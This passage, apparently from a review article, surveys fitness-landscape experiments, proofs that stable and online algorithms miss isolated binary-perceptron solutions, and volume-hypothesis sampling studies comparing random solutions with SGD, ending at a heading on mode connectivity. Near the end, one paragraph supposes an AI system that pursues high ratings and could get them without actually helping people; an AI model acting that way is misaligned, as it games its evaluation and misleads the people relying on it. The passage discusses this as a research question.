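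Li and Zhang also dispute that the DHFR landscape is very rugged. Papkou and colleagues had compared its 514 peaks with the number expected if fitness were random, about 644. Each genotype has 27 neighbours, so a random genotype has a 1/28 chance of being fitter than all of them, and 1/28 of the 18,029 working variants is about 644. But many neighbours of a working variant do not work and so have lower fitness, which makes the variant's chance of being a peak higher than 1/28. When Li and Zhang shuffled the fitness values among the working variants only, they got 1,487 peaks on average. When they shuffled all the values, they got 5,913. The real landscape has 35 per cent as many peaks as a random one by the first comparison and 9 per cent by the second.

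The table gives the second kind of comparison for the landscapes Li and Zhang examined, and for TetR from the data of Westmann and colleagues.

| Landscape | Variable positions | Genotypes | Peaks | Peaks compared with shuffled fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHFR, connected part | 9 DNA bases | 135,178 | 514 | 9% |
| DHFR, all measured variants | 9 DNA bases | 261,382 | 4,055 | 43% |
| Site where ribosomes attach, *E. coli* | 9 bases | 197,890 | 2,388 | 27% |
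| Transfer RNA, yeast | 10 bases, two or three letters each | 4,176 | 85 | 27% |
| Coronavirus spike protein | 15, two letters each | 32,739 | 135 | 7% |
| Sea anemone fluorescent protein | 13 amino acids, two letters each | 8,192 | 75 | 13% |
| GB1 | 4 amino acids | 149,362 | 182 | 9% |
| TetR binding site | 8 DNA bases | 17,765 | 2,092 | 77% |

Including all the DHFR variants multiplies the number of peaks by eight. Nearly all the added variants are nonfunctional enzymes, so many of the extra peaks probably come from measurement noise.

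Li and Zhang think that ruggedness matters more than basin size for reaching high peaks. They simulated landscapes in which fitness falls steadily with distance from the best genotype, then added random variation. With little variation, 96 per cent of walks reached the highest 14 per cent of peaks; with a lot, only 26 per cent did. Across these landscapes, ruggedness affected success far more than the correlation between height and basin size did. The measured landscapes were about as easy to climb as simulated ones of the same size and ruggedness, or somewhat harder. If Li and Zhang are right, the DHFR result was surprising only because nobody had worked out what to expect from such a landscape.

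Ruggedness alone does not determine how often walks succeed either. By the measure in the table, the full DHFR landscape is more than three times as rugged as the fluorescent protein landscape, yet 69 per cent of walks succeed on the DHFR landscape and only 32 per cent on the other. The landscapes also differ in size and in the number of letters, so Li and Zhang matched each with a simulated one of the same size. The fluorescent protein landscape was harder to climb than its match, so something besides size and ruggedness must affect the outcome. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that reachability depends on the details of each landscape.

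The difficulty of a search also depends on how good the solution must be. *Evolvability-enhancing mutations in the fitness landscapes of an RNA and a protein* simulated 10,000 walks on an RNA landscape, starting from genotypes in the bottom 5 per cent for fitness. After ten steps, the median walk had reached 92 per cent of the maximum fitness, but only 6 per cent of walks were within 5 per cent of the maximum and none had reached it. A population may therefore find a good solution easily even when it is very unlikely to find the best one.

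### The size of the measured regions

These landscapes cover four to 15 variable positions, while natural genes have hundreds or thousands. The experimenters also chose positions in molecules that already worked, often positions known to matter. The results describe evolution near a working molecule but do not establish how a population could travel from one working molecule to a distant one.

More positions could make high peaks easier or harder to reach. Each added position gives every genotype new neighbours, so some apparent peaks will turn out to have a path to higher fitness. The computed maps of Greenbury and colleagues suggest that such paths can make high peaks much easier to reach. But Li and Zhang note that in very large landscapes the main difficulty may be finding a fitter genotype among many equally fit ones.

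The measured landscapes are a poor test of that difficulty, because most analyses treat every difference in fitness as real, which leaves no neutral networks for populations to drift on. The DHFR experiment had little power to detect fitness differences below 5 per cent, and 11 per cent of neighbouring variants differ by less than that. When the researchers treated these differences as neutral, populations could still reach the high peaks, but the walks took longer.

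## Theorems on the binary perceptron

Laboratory landscapes cover only a few positions, so they don't show what a search finds in a very large space with many equally good solutions. Mathematicians have proved much of the answer for the binary perceptron, a simple neural network. Almost all of its solutions are of a kind that large classes of successful algorithms almost never find.

The binary perceptron is a single artificial neuron with N weights, each either +1 or −1. It multiplies each of N input numbers by the matching weight, adds the results and outputs yes or no according to the sign of the sum. Training means finding weights that give the right answers on M examples. In the standard version, the inputs and the right answers are both random. Reversing the signs of the inputs in every example whose answer should be no turns each example into a constraint that the weighted sum must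 be at least zero. A solution is a setting of the weights that satisfies all M constraints, and the constraint density is α = M/N. Harder versions require each sum to exceed some positive margin.

Each constraint rules out about half of all settings, so with M constraints, an average of about 2^(−M) of all settings are solutions. With 1,000 weights and 300 constraints, that fraction is about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹, far too small to find a solution by random drawing. Solutions still exist up to a density of about 0.833 constraints per weight. The physicists Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard predicted this limit in 1989, and mathematicians completed the proof in 2026.

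### A network with four weights

Take four weights a, b, c and d and three constraints:

3a − 3b + c + 2d ≥ 0

−3a + 3b + c + 2d ≥ 0

−a − b + c + 2d ≥ 0

If a and b differ, one of the first two sums is at most −6 + 3 = −3, so a and b must be equal. The first two constraints then reduce to c + 2d ≥ 0, which forces d to be +1. The third constraint now fails only if a and b are +1 and c is −1. Three of the 16 settings remain: ++++, −−++ and −−−+.

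The last two solutions differ in a single weight, so a search can step from one to the other. But ++++ is isolated, because flipping any one of its weights breaks a constraint. Picking a solution at random would give the isolated one a third of the time.

A simple algorithm adds up each weight's coefficients over the three constraints and gives the weight the sign of the total. The totals are −1, −1, 3 and 6, so the algorithm returns −−++, which belongs to the connected pair. This solution also satisfies the constraints by a wider margin, since its smallest sum is 3, compared with 1 for ++++. The coefficients are hand-picked, but something similar happens in large random instances.

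### Isolated solutions and successful algorithms

Krauth and Mézard's calculation also suggested that typical solutions lie in tiny clusters far apart from one another. Later physicists sharpened this into a prediction called strong freezing, which holds that any other solution to a typical one differs from it in at least some fixed fraction of the weights. *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (Gong and Li, 2026) traces this prediction through the literature.

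In many other random problems, such as colouring a random graph, solutions break up into separate clusters only above a certain density, and known algorithms often start to fail near that density. In the binary perceptron, physicists predicted that solutions are isolated at every positive density. Some wrongly concluded that no efficient algorithm could find solutions at any positive density, a view that Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026) recount in *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*. Jeong Han Kim and James Roche had proved in 1998 that a simple algorithm finds solutions at densities below 0.005, and other algorithms worked at far higher densities in simulations.

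Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015), in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*, proposed that these algorithms find rare solutions that lie in dense clusters. They started random walks from solutions that algorithms had found, moving to neighbouring solutions by changing one weight at a time. The walks could change a constant fraction of the weights, which would be impossible from an isolated solution.

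Baldassi and colleagues also explained why earlier calculations had missed the clusters. Those calculations counted every solution equally, so the isolated majority dominated the result. Baldassi and colleagues gave more weight to solutions with many others nearby, and found extremely dense regions. They used a method from statistical physics that does not amount to a proof.

In a variant of the problem, another perceptron, called the teacher, supplies the right answers. The teacher's weights are a solution, and in this analysis they are as isolated as typical solutions. The solutions that algorithms found predicted the teacher's answers to new inputs better than typical solutions did. The solution a search finds can therefore affect how the network behaves on new inputs.

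### A rare cluster that an algorithm can find

Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, proved that such a cluster exists at low density and that an efficient algorithm finds solutions in it. Their algorithm develops Kim and Roche's idea and works in rounds:

1. Set most of the weights arbitrarily.
2. Set the next block of weights by majority vote, giving each weight the sign that raises the sums of more constraints.
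3. Repeat with smaller blocks, counting only the constraints whose sums are still lowest.

The running time grows as N².

Because the first block is arbitrary, one can change a single weight in it and run the later rounds again to get another solution. Abbe and colleagues show how to connect two such solutions through a series of solutions, each differing from the next in one weight. Repeating this until every weight in the first block has been flipped changes nearly every weight in the perceptron. For any small ε, if the density is low enough, the algorithm's output almost certainly lies in a cluster containing two solutions that differ in at least a fraction 1 − ε of their weights.

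Such movement is possible when a solution satisfies the constraints with room to spare. If all inputs are +1 or −1, flipping one weight changes each sum by 2, so a solution whose sums are all at least 20 remains a solution after any ten flips. Abbe and colleagues prove the much stronger result that almost all solutions satisfying a stricter margin than the problem requires lie in clusters that stretch across a constant fraction of the weights.

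### Almost every solution is isolated

In October 2026 Gong and Li proved strong freezing at every positive density. They showed that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−c√N), all but a fraction e^(−c√N) of the solutions have no other solution within δN flips. The positive constants c and δ depend on the density but not on N.

A rough calculation shows why. In a solution with 10,000 weights and 3,000 constraints, a typical sum is about 100 in size (the square root of 10,000), and flipping one weight changes it by about 2. The flip therefore breaks any given constraint about 0.6 per cent of the time, which is about 19 of the 3,000 on average. The chance that it breaks none is about five in a billion, so with only 10,000 weights to flip, the solution almost certainly has no neighbour.

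Flipping k weights moves each sum by about √k times as much as flipping one, so the chance that the result is still a solution is roughly e^(−19√k). The number of ways to choose k weights grows faster than this chance shrinks, so the expected number of solutions k flips away exceeds one from about six flips. In larger networks at the same density, this happens when about one weight in 2,000 is flipped. Isolated solutions may therefore have other solutions fairly close by, but a search that changes one weight at a time and accepts only solutions cannot reach them.

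The count is biased towards instances with unusually many solutions, because it fixes a solution first and then draws constraints to fit it. Earlier proofs could correct for this bias only in symmetric versions of the problem, such as one in which each sum must stay close to zero, where the number of solutions varies little enough between instances. In the standard version it varies far too much. Gong and Li avoided this problem by randomising the number of constraints in a way that made the numbers of different kinds of constraint independent. They could then bound the fraction of solutions with near neighbours without knowing how many solutions there were.

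In the binary perceptron at low constraint density, one cluster of solutions stretches across almost the whole space but contains a vanishing fraction of the solutions. This differs from randomly scattered fitness landscapes, where most viable genotypes join the giant cluster once viable genotypes are common enough.

### Why stable algorithms miss isolated solutions

The existence of a rare cluster does not rule out algorithms that find isolated solutions. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, studied this question for stable algorithms. An algorithm is stable if mixing a little fresh random noise into the data almost always changes only a vanishing fraction of the weights it returns. They proved two results, which hold at every density and for any fixed isolation distance δN:

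- A stable algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.842 in large networks.
- If a stable algorithm's probability of finding a solution tends to 1, its probability of finding an isolated one tends to 0.

Both proofs start from the fragility of isolated solutions. Since flipping any one weight breaks a constraint, an isolated solution must satisfy some constraint only barely. A little noise then breaks that constraint about half the time. The same holds for every nearby setting of the weights, so after the noise each setting in the area has at most about a 1/2 chance of being a solution.

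If a stable algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability S, the noise hardly moves its output. So for some data, the small region around the old output must have a probability of about S or more of containing exactly one solution. No single setting accounts for much more than half of this probability, so one can split the region into two parts that each have a probability of at least S/3 of containing the solution. Since these two probabilities add up to about S or more, their product is at least about 2S²/9.

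But settings that are close together tend to work or fail together. The chance that both parts contain a solution is therefore at least 2S²/9. In that case the region contains two solutions, which can happen with probability at most 1 − S. So

2S²/9 ≤ 1 − S,

which gives S ≤ (3√17 − 9)/4, or about 0.842.

The second result uses the same tendency in reverse, since both parts are also likely to be empty together. If a stable algorithm often returned isolated solutions, adding a little noise to the data would often leave no solution near its output. The algorithm would then often fail on the noisy data, so it could not succeed almost always.

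The limit of 0.842 comes from the proof, and no algorithm is known to come near it. Gong and colleagues list lowering the limit to zero as an open problem. Kim and Roche's algorithm is provably stable, so its output is almost never isolated. Gong and colleagues expect the same stability from the algorithm of Abbe and colleagues, but have not proved it.

Strong freezing and the second result together show that nearly all solutions are isolated, but a stable algorithm that almost always finds a solution almost never returns an isolated one.

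Even a correct count of solutions by type can lead to a badly wrong prediction of which type a search will find. Isolated solutions are common as a type, but each forms a cluster by itself. At low density, the algorithm of Abbe and colleagues ends in an unusually large cluster, much as RNA populations tend to find shapes with many sequences.

### Online algorithms

The algorithm with the best proved guarantee is not known to be stable. Jo and Lee (2026) designed this online algorithm in *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron*. It sets the weights one at a time, reading the numbers that each weight multiplies in all M constraints and fixing that weight before it reads the numbers for the next.

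*Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (Li and Schoenbach, November 2026) proves that, for every online algorithm, the probability of finding an isolated solution tends to zero as the network grows. This holds at every density, even for algorithms with unlimited time and memory. It also holds for a much weaker kind of isolation, in which the nearest other solution need only be slightly more than (log N)⁴ flips away.

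The proof concerns the last few weights the algorithm sets. Once fewer weights remain than the isolation distance, at most one way of setting them can produce an isolated solution, because two such solutions would be too close together. Each remaining weight then has one correct sign. The numbers for these weights could have arrived in any order, so a successful algorithm has to get each sign right even if that weight comes next. Li and Schoenbach show that, from some point on, such an algorithm must set all the remaining weights by one fixed rule.

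Under a fixed rule, the remaining weights add independent random amounts to each sum, so the totals roughly follow a bell curve. For the solution to be isolated, at least one constraint must be only barely satisfied, which means the totals must fall in a thin layer just inside the boundary of the allowed region. Totals rarely fall in this layer.

This result rules out even occasional success, which the bound of 0.842 does not. Running a stable algorithm many times would not obviously make occasional success reliable. Li and Schoenbach point out that there is no obvious efficient way to check whether a solution is isolated, since that requires ruling out every other setting within a large distance.

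### The open threshold

Efficient algorithms now work at densities much of the way to 0.833, but not all the way. In 2025 Shuangping Li, Tselil Schramm and Kangjie Zhou proved that a method based on linear programming works up to a density of 0.1. *State Evolution and Universality of Iterated Linear Programs for the Binary Perceptron* (Zhang and Li, 2026) extends this method. The extended algorithm first lets each weight take any value from −1 to +1 and moves as far as the constraints allow in a random direction. It then fixes the weights that have reached −1 or +1 and repeats this with the others, loosening the constraints slightly each time. Finally, it rounds any remaining weights.

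| Density | What is known at zero margin |
|---|---|
| Below 0.005 | Kim and Roche's algorithm works (proved in 1998) |
| Up to 0.1 | Li, Schramm and Zhou's algorithm works (proved in 2025) |
| Below 0.327 | Jo and Lee's online algorithm works (proved in 2026) |
| Above 0.367 | No online algorithm works reliably (proved in 2026) |
| 0.60 | Zhang and Li's algorithm works, on numerical evidence |
| About 0.74 | Other algorithms work in simulations |
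| Above 0.833 | No solutions exist |

The limit at 0.367 applies only to online algorithms, so it doesn't cover Zhang and Li's algorithm, which reads all the data before it fixes any weight. Another well-studied class, which includes many gradient-based methods, consists of algorithms whose output changes at most in proportion to the change in the data. Zhang and Li's algorithm falls outside this class too, because a tiny change in the data can make its intermediate solution jump. Huang and colleagues worked out exactly what algorithms in this class can achieve on a broad family of perceptron problems, but their result is in terms of an equation that nobody has yet solved for the binary perceptron. Their analysis also defines a "rare dense cluster" precisely as a family of solutions arranged like the leaves of a densely branching tree.

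Nobody knows the highest density at which an efficient algorithm can work. Abbe and colleagues asked whether it is the density at which the wide cluster disappears, and Gong and Li still describe that question as open. Baldassi and colleagues speculated that the connected structure around the dense regions breaks up near a density of 0.77, a little above the densities that algorithms reach in simulations. But the proof that a cluster spans nearly the whole space applies only at low density.

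### From one neuron to deep networks

The isolation depends on the weights being discrete. If they can vary continuously and only their overall size is fixed, the solutions at zero margin form a single connected region, and efficient algorithms find solutions whenever they exist, up to a density of 2. Weights with more than two allowed values behave more like binary weights. According to the calculations in *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016), most of their solutions are isolated, but there are also dense regions that algorithms can reach.

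The theorems also assume random data and a single layer. Baldassi and colleagues trained networks with several layers of binary weights on images of handwritten digits. The networks learned every training example and misclassified as few as 1.25 per cent of new images. Random walks again suggested that the solutions lay in large connected clusters, though this evidence is experimental. Low-loss paths between ordinary deep networks have to be studied in separate experiments.

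The theorems also classify solutions only by their distance from one another. Two solutions of the same type can give different answers to new inputs, and a single neuron trained on random answers has nothing that corresponds to a goal.

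## Sampling experiments on the volume of neural-network solutions

A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit those examples in a vast number of ways, many of which give wrong answers on other inputs. Trained networks nevertheless tend to generalise, meaning they also do well on new inputs. One explanation is that SGD favours good solutions. Another is that good solutions take up most of the volume of weight space that fits the training examples, so training finds them for much the same reason that evolution finds common RNA shapes. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by drawing weights at random, keeping those that fit the training examples, and comparing them with the solutions SGD finds.

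### From weights to functions

Louis, who had studied RNA shapes with Dingle and Schaper, helped apply the idea of a genotype–phenotype map to neural networks. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) defined a parameter–function map, which maps each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Many settings give the same function. A function's share is the probability that weights drawn at random from a stated distribution produce it.

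Dingle, Camargo and Louis had already derived a limit on such shares that applies to many maps, including the one from RNA sequences to shapes. Let K be the complexity of an output, meaning the length in bits of its shortest description. Its share is then at most about

2^(−aK + b),

where a and b depend on the map but not on the output. The limit holds because a common output always has a short description. Anyone who knows the map can work out every output's share and give the most common outputs the shortest codes, so an output with a share of 1/1,000 needs only about ten bits. If the map itself is simple to describe, an output that takes 1,000 bits to describe cannot be common. But the limit does not prove that a map favours simple outputs, since a map could also give every output the same tiny share.

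Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore tested a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, such functions, and the network can compute almost all of them. They drew up to ten billion settings of the weights and found that the function ranked r by frequency had a share of about 1/(89r). If this pattern holds for all the functions, the most common one takes up about 1 per cent of the volume, and the top 2 × 10¹⁹, about one in 2 × 10¹⁹ of the total, take up half. All the common functions were simple, so the network has the same kind of bias as RNA. Researchers call it simplicity bias.

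In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) explain how a simple function can gain so much volume. They study networks of neurons called ReLUs. A ReLU adds a constant to the weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a small network can compute a function, a larger one can use some of its neurons to copy that network and give the rest constants so negative that they always output zero. The weights on the outgoing connections of these unused neurons can then take any value without changing the function. These weights are like the free positions in an RNA sequence, and a function that needs fewer neurons leaves more weights free.

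Madhow and Wang use this to prove that random solutions can generalise. Suppose a network of width w and depth d can closely match the true function, and someone picks at random from all the settings of a larger network, of width W and depth D, that fit n examples. With high probability, the chance of a wrong answer on a new input is then at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. For w = 5, d = 2, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the bound becomes useful once n exceeds about 100,000, although the larger network has about nine million weights. Madhow and Wang acknowledge that nobody trains networks by picking settings at random, so the theorem does not describe SGD.

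### SGD compared with random sampling

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether SGD finds functions in proportion to their shares. They trained a network on 10,000 handwritten digits to tell odd from even, stopping as soon as it got every training image right. They recorded its answers on 100 test images and treated each possible list of answers as a separate function. After a million training runs from different starting weights, they counted how often each list came up.

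They also needed to know how often each list would come up among random weights that fit the training images. Drawing such weights directly would take far too long, so they used a Gaussian process, which describes random networks exactly if the layers are infinitely wide.

The two methods gave very similar results. On average, SGD got 1.88 per cent of the test images wrong and random sampling got 1.61 per cent wrong. Lists that both methods found accounted for 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs. A few tens of lists made up 90 per cent of the outcomes, and their probabilities under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average probability of a list is only about 10⁻³⁰. Mingard and colleagues also found good agreement for other types of network and for clothing images, film reviews and measurements of the ionosphere.

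The predicted number of errors depends heavily on how the lists are weighted. If every list has the same weight, the expected number is about 50 in 100, and only about one list in 10²⁵ has three or fewer. Weighting the lists by volume gives the correct prediction of one or two errors.

The same group later linked good generalisation more directly to simplicity bias. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023; *Nature Communications*, 2025), they changed the random weights in a way that weakened the bias towards simple functions, and the networks generalised worse.

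### Guess and check

In 2022 Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis. It holds that, among the settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more volume than those that don't, and that SGD finds them mainly because of this larger volume. The first claim could be true even if volume had no effect on which settings SGD finds.

Chiang and colleagues tested the hypothesis with real networks instead of an infinite-width formula. They drew weights at random until a network fitted the training images, a method they call guess and check. At similar loss, these networks did about as well on new images as networks trained with SGD.

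Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that this result depended on the starting weights. They produced 2,000 networks with each method, using 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. When SGD started from weights drawn evenly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, it scored 83.6 per cent on new images, against 82.8 per cent for guess and check. With standard starting weights, SGD scored 96.3 per cent, while the score for guess and check hardly changed.

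In these networks, multiplying all the weights in a layer by ten multiplies the outputs by ten but doesn't change the predicted classes, so the scale of the weights does not affect guess and check. It does affect SGD, because large outputs bring the loss close to zero as soon as the predictions are right, which leaves almost no gradient. With smaller starting weights, SGD keeps reducing the loss after it has fitted every example, and moves the boundary between the two classes further from the training images.

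Peleg and Hein also ran SGD starting from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted all 16 training images, yet further training improved nearly all of them on new images. With this little data, the solutions that generalise best therefore occupy only a small share of the volume that fits the training images, but SGD can still find them.

Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, but those found by guess and check did about equally well at every width. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width came from SGD. Extra layers made guess-and-check networks generalise worse, and SGD-trained networks either got worse too or stayed the same, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture.

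The sampling experiments could not go beyond 32 training images. Randomly guessing yes-or-no labels gets all of them right about once in 65,000 tries for 16 images and about once in four billion for 32. For 600 images in ten classes, the chance is 10⁻⁶⁰⁰.

### Measuring volume with a guided walk

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a method from physicists' simulations of molecules to measure volumes too small to find by random sampling. In many of their models, most of the low-loss volume consisted of networks with test accuracy similar to or better than that of networks trained with carefully tuned SGD. They call this the "high-entropy advantage", since entropy is the logarithm of volume. In one example, the advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough.

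*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) had reported a similar advantage in small networks. In *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), networks that had learned arithmetic with remainders were then made to memorise noisy data. Networks sampled by volume kept about 95 per cent accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, a variant of SGD, fell to about 75 per cent.

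Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the experiments disagree because they used different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein had at most 32 training images, and Yang and colleagues had far more. Pakman and colleagues tested sizes in between, with 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes. They restricted each weight to +1 or −1, as in the binary perceptron, so the volume of a set of solutions is the number of weight settings in it. Their base network had 75,958 weights, a deeper one 76,282 and a wider one 151,862.

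They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which estimates how many settings have each combination of training accuracy and test accuracy. It works as follows:

1. Give every combination the same estimated count and start from some setting of the weights.
2. Flip a few weights at random (three to nine in these experiments) and measure the new network's accuracies.
3. If the new combination has a lower estimated count than the current one, accept the change. Otherwise, accept it with a probability equal to the current combination's estimate divided by the new one's.
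4. Multiply the estimate for the combination where the walk now stands by a factor, which starts at about 2.718.
5. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, replace the factor with its square root, reset the visit counts and return to step 2. Stop when the factor is almost 1.

Suppose 1,000 settings have one combination of accuracies and ten have another. An ordinary random walk would visit the larger group 100 times as often. With this method, the two groups get equal visits only when the estimate for the larger group is 100 times the estimate for the smaller one, which is the ratio the researchers want to know. Rare combinations therefore end up with as many visits as common ones. Pakman and colleagues saved time by covering only networks with at most five training errors and a limited range of test accuracies, but the longest run still took 645 hours.

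The table gives the test accuracy, in per cent, of three kinds of network with the same architecture. The first figure is the accuracy at which perfectly fitting settings are most numerous, which is roughly what a random solution would score. The second is for networks trained on small batches (SGD), and the third is for networks trained on all the images at once, which removes the batch noise. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing.

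| Data and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 55.9 / 58.7 | 66.6 / 78.3 / 83.2 | 75.0 / 81.7 / 88.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 46.2 / 55.2 | 70.5 / 77.0 / 78.8 | 72.9 / 80.0 / 85.5 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 58.0 / 59.5 | 68.7 / 83.6 / 84.1 | 77.1 / 87.3 / 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 56.3 / 58.8 | 62.1 / 69.4 / 76.5 | 67.3 / 75.7 / 76.4 |
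| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 49.9 / 53.6 | 61.5 / 67.6 / 72.8 | 65.6 / 72.4 / 71.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 59.0 / 61.2 | 62.0 / 76.9 / 77.5 | 68.1 / 79.8 / 79.6 |

SGD's lead over random solutions shrank in all six rows as the data grew from 30 to 600 images. For the base network on MNIST, it fell from 27.4 percentage points to 6.7. The peak became sharper with more data, so random solutions differed less from one another. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training method's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that volume matters more as data increase.

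The trend is less clear between 300 and 600 images, where SGD's lead fell in three rows and rose slightly in the other three. The gap also can't be as large when both methods score well. On MNIST with the base network, random solutions made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training at 30 images and 2.2 times as many at 600. Random solutions scored lower than trained networks in every comparison, and nobody has shown that the gap would close with more data. Yang and colleagues also used different kinds of network, so the amount of data may not be the only reason for the disagreement.

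### The chance of drawing a trained network

Nobody can sample a language model's solutions in this way, but one can estimate the volume of the region around a single trained network where its outputs barely change. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start at the trained weights and measure how far they can move in each of many random directions before the outputs change by more than a small amount. In a space with n dimensions, the region's volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ, where r is the distance in each direction. They then weight the volume by the distribution of starting weights used in training to estimate the probability that random starting weights would already lie in this region.

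For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated probability is one in 10^360,000,000, or about 12 factors of ten per weight. The true probability is almost certainly higher, because a sample of 1,000 directions will almost always miss the ones in which the region extends furthest, and those contribute most to the average. A direction in which the region extends 1 per cent further than in another adds about 10^134,000 times as much. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for it, but they do not know how close the resulting estimate is to the true value.

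They also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights each. Both fitted the normal training images, but the researchers had trained one to do badly on a separate set. The region around that network was smaller, as the volume hypothesis predicts. But the total volume of bad solutions depends on the number of such regions as well as their size, and tiny regions can add up, as the isolated solutions of the binary perceptron do.

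Scherlis and Belrose separate the effect of volume from the effect of training with a simple identity. If A and B are two kinds of solution that both fit the training data, then

P(A)/P(B) = (volume of A / volume of B) × (average density in A / average density in B).

P is the probability that training ends in a given kind of solution. The density at a point is the probability that training ends there divided by the probability that it started there. Before training, the density is 1 everywhere, so P depends only on volume. If solutions of kind A have a thousandth of the volume of kind B but 10,000 times B's density after training, training produces A ten times as often as B.

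According to the strong volume hypothesis, training draws weights with probability proportional to their starting probability times e^(−loss), so the density ratio stays at 1 for solutions that fit equally well. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. They find it more plausible that densities differ, but by less than volumes do, in which case volume could still determine most outcomes.

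### Why training departs from volume

SGD moves downhill from its starting weights, so the chance that it finds a solution depends on how many starting points lead there. A small low-loss region can collect runs from a large part of the space, just as a small lake can collect water from a large valley. Peleg and Hein found that the scale of the starting weights also matters.

The gradient also changes which solutions training finds, because weights settle faster in steep directions than in gentle ones. Suppose a bowl-shaped loss is four times as steeply curved in one direction as in another, and many runs start with the same spread in both. After one unit of time without noise, the spread has shrunk to e⁻¹ (0.37) of its starting value in the gentle direction and e⁻⁴ (0.018) in the steep one, so it is about 20 times as wide in the gentle direction. Sampling in proportion to e^(−loss) would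 make it twice as wide. The gradient can also keep moving the weights after every training answer is correct. In 2018 Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved that when a straight boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent on a common loss converges to the boundary furthest from the nearest examples, which a random choice among the boundaries that fit the examples would rarely pick.

Noise from the random batches makes the weights drift towards flat regions. If the loss forms a valley with a level floor and walls that are steeper at one end, each batch's slightly different gradient knocks the weights a little way up a wall. The downhill direction there points back to the floor but also slightly towards the end with gentler walls, because the loss at the same sideways distance from the floor is lower at that end. Over many steps, the weights drift towards the gentler end. If the loss is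 ½h(x)y², where x is the position along the valley and y is the sideways distance from the floor, the slope along the valley is ½h′(x)y². This is zero on the floor but not when noise keeps y away from zero.

A valley with gentler walls is also wider, so sampling by volume would favour it too. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains that SGD would behave like such a sampler if its noise were constant and equally strong in all directions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes SGD with a fixed step size as moving towards an optimum and then bouncing around it in a stable pattern. But SGD's noise tends to be stronger in steep directions, which keeps the weights further up the steep walls than equal noise would and so strengthens the drift away from them. Even with equal noise, the weights could take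 unrealistically long to spread over the whole landscape.

It is less clear how much the drift towards flat regions helps networks generalise. Many studies have linked flat regions to better generalisation, but rescaling the weights can often make a flat solution sharp without changing the function the network computes. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, full-batch training did better than SGD in 16 of 18 comparisons, so batch noise cannot explain why trained networks beat random ones there.

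Volume can be hard to define because a single function can extend over an infinite range of weights. For example, a network that multiplies its input by u and then by v computes the same function if u doubles and v halves. Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, handle this by penalising large weights and then reducing the penalty towards zero. They find that when noise is equal in all directions, volume favours switched-off neurons in ReLU networks. For some kinds of loss, nearly all the probability ends up on networks that output zero, an outcome they call "neural heat death". Sampling by volume for long enough could therefore undo learning. Their model leaves out the uneven noise of SGD.

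### From image labels to goals

Most of these experiments used images, which suit simplicity bias unusually well. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced ReLUs with functions that an algorithm had tuned for accuracy on new data. For image classification, tuning improved accuracy little, and functions that started as ReLUs ended up close to ReLUs. For numerical prediction, tabular data and some arithmetic tasks, the tuned functions helped networks find more complex solutions, which generalised better. A large volume of simple solutions is therefore an advantage only when the right solution is simple in the same sense.

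Test accuracy is also a poor proxy for a system's goal. Pakman and colleagues point out that whether a solution generalises depends on the data used to judge it, not just on the training set. The test images came from the same source as the training images, so the experiments did not distinguish between networks that would agree on those images but differ on unusual ones. Unusual cases can matter most for telling goals apart. An AI system that aims to help people and one that aims to get high ratings might behave identically in training but differently when they can get a high rating without helping.

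To compare the volumes of those two goals, researchers would need a way to tell which goal a network has, and a sampling method that works on networks large enough to have goals. The networks Pakman and colleagues sampled had at most about 152,000 weights and only sorted pictures into ten classes. Such experiments can help explain why overfitting is rare, a fact some writers cite in the debate on AI goals, but they do not measure what share of the parameter space any goal occupies.

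## Path and perturbation experiments on trained networks

Sampling can estimate how much of the parameter space a kind of solution takes up, but not whether the solutions connect. Weights vary continuously, so the counterpart of a walk across a neutral network is an unbroken path between two trained networks along which the loss stays low. In 2018, Timur Garipov and colleagues and, separately, Felix Draxler and colleagues reported such paths between image classifiers. Researchers call this finding mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a trained network with low loss.

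### Paths between separately trained networks

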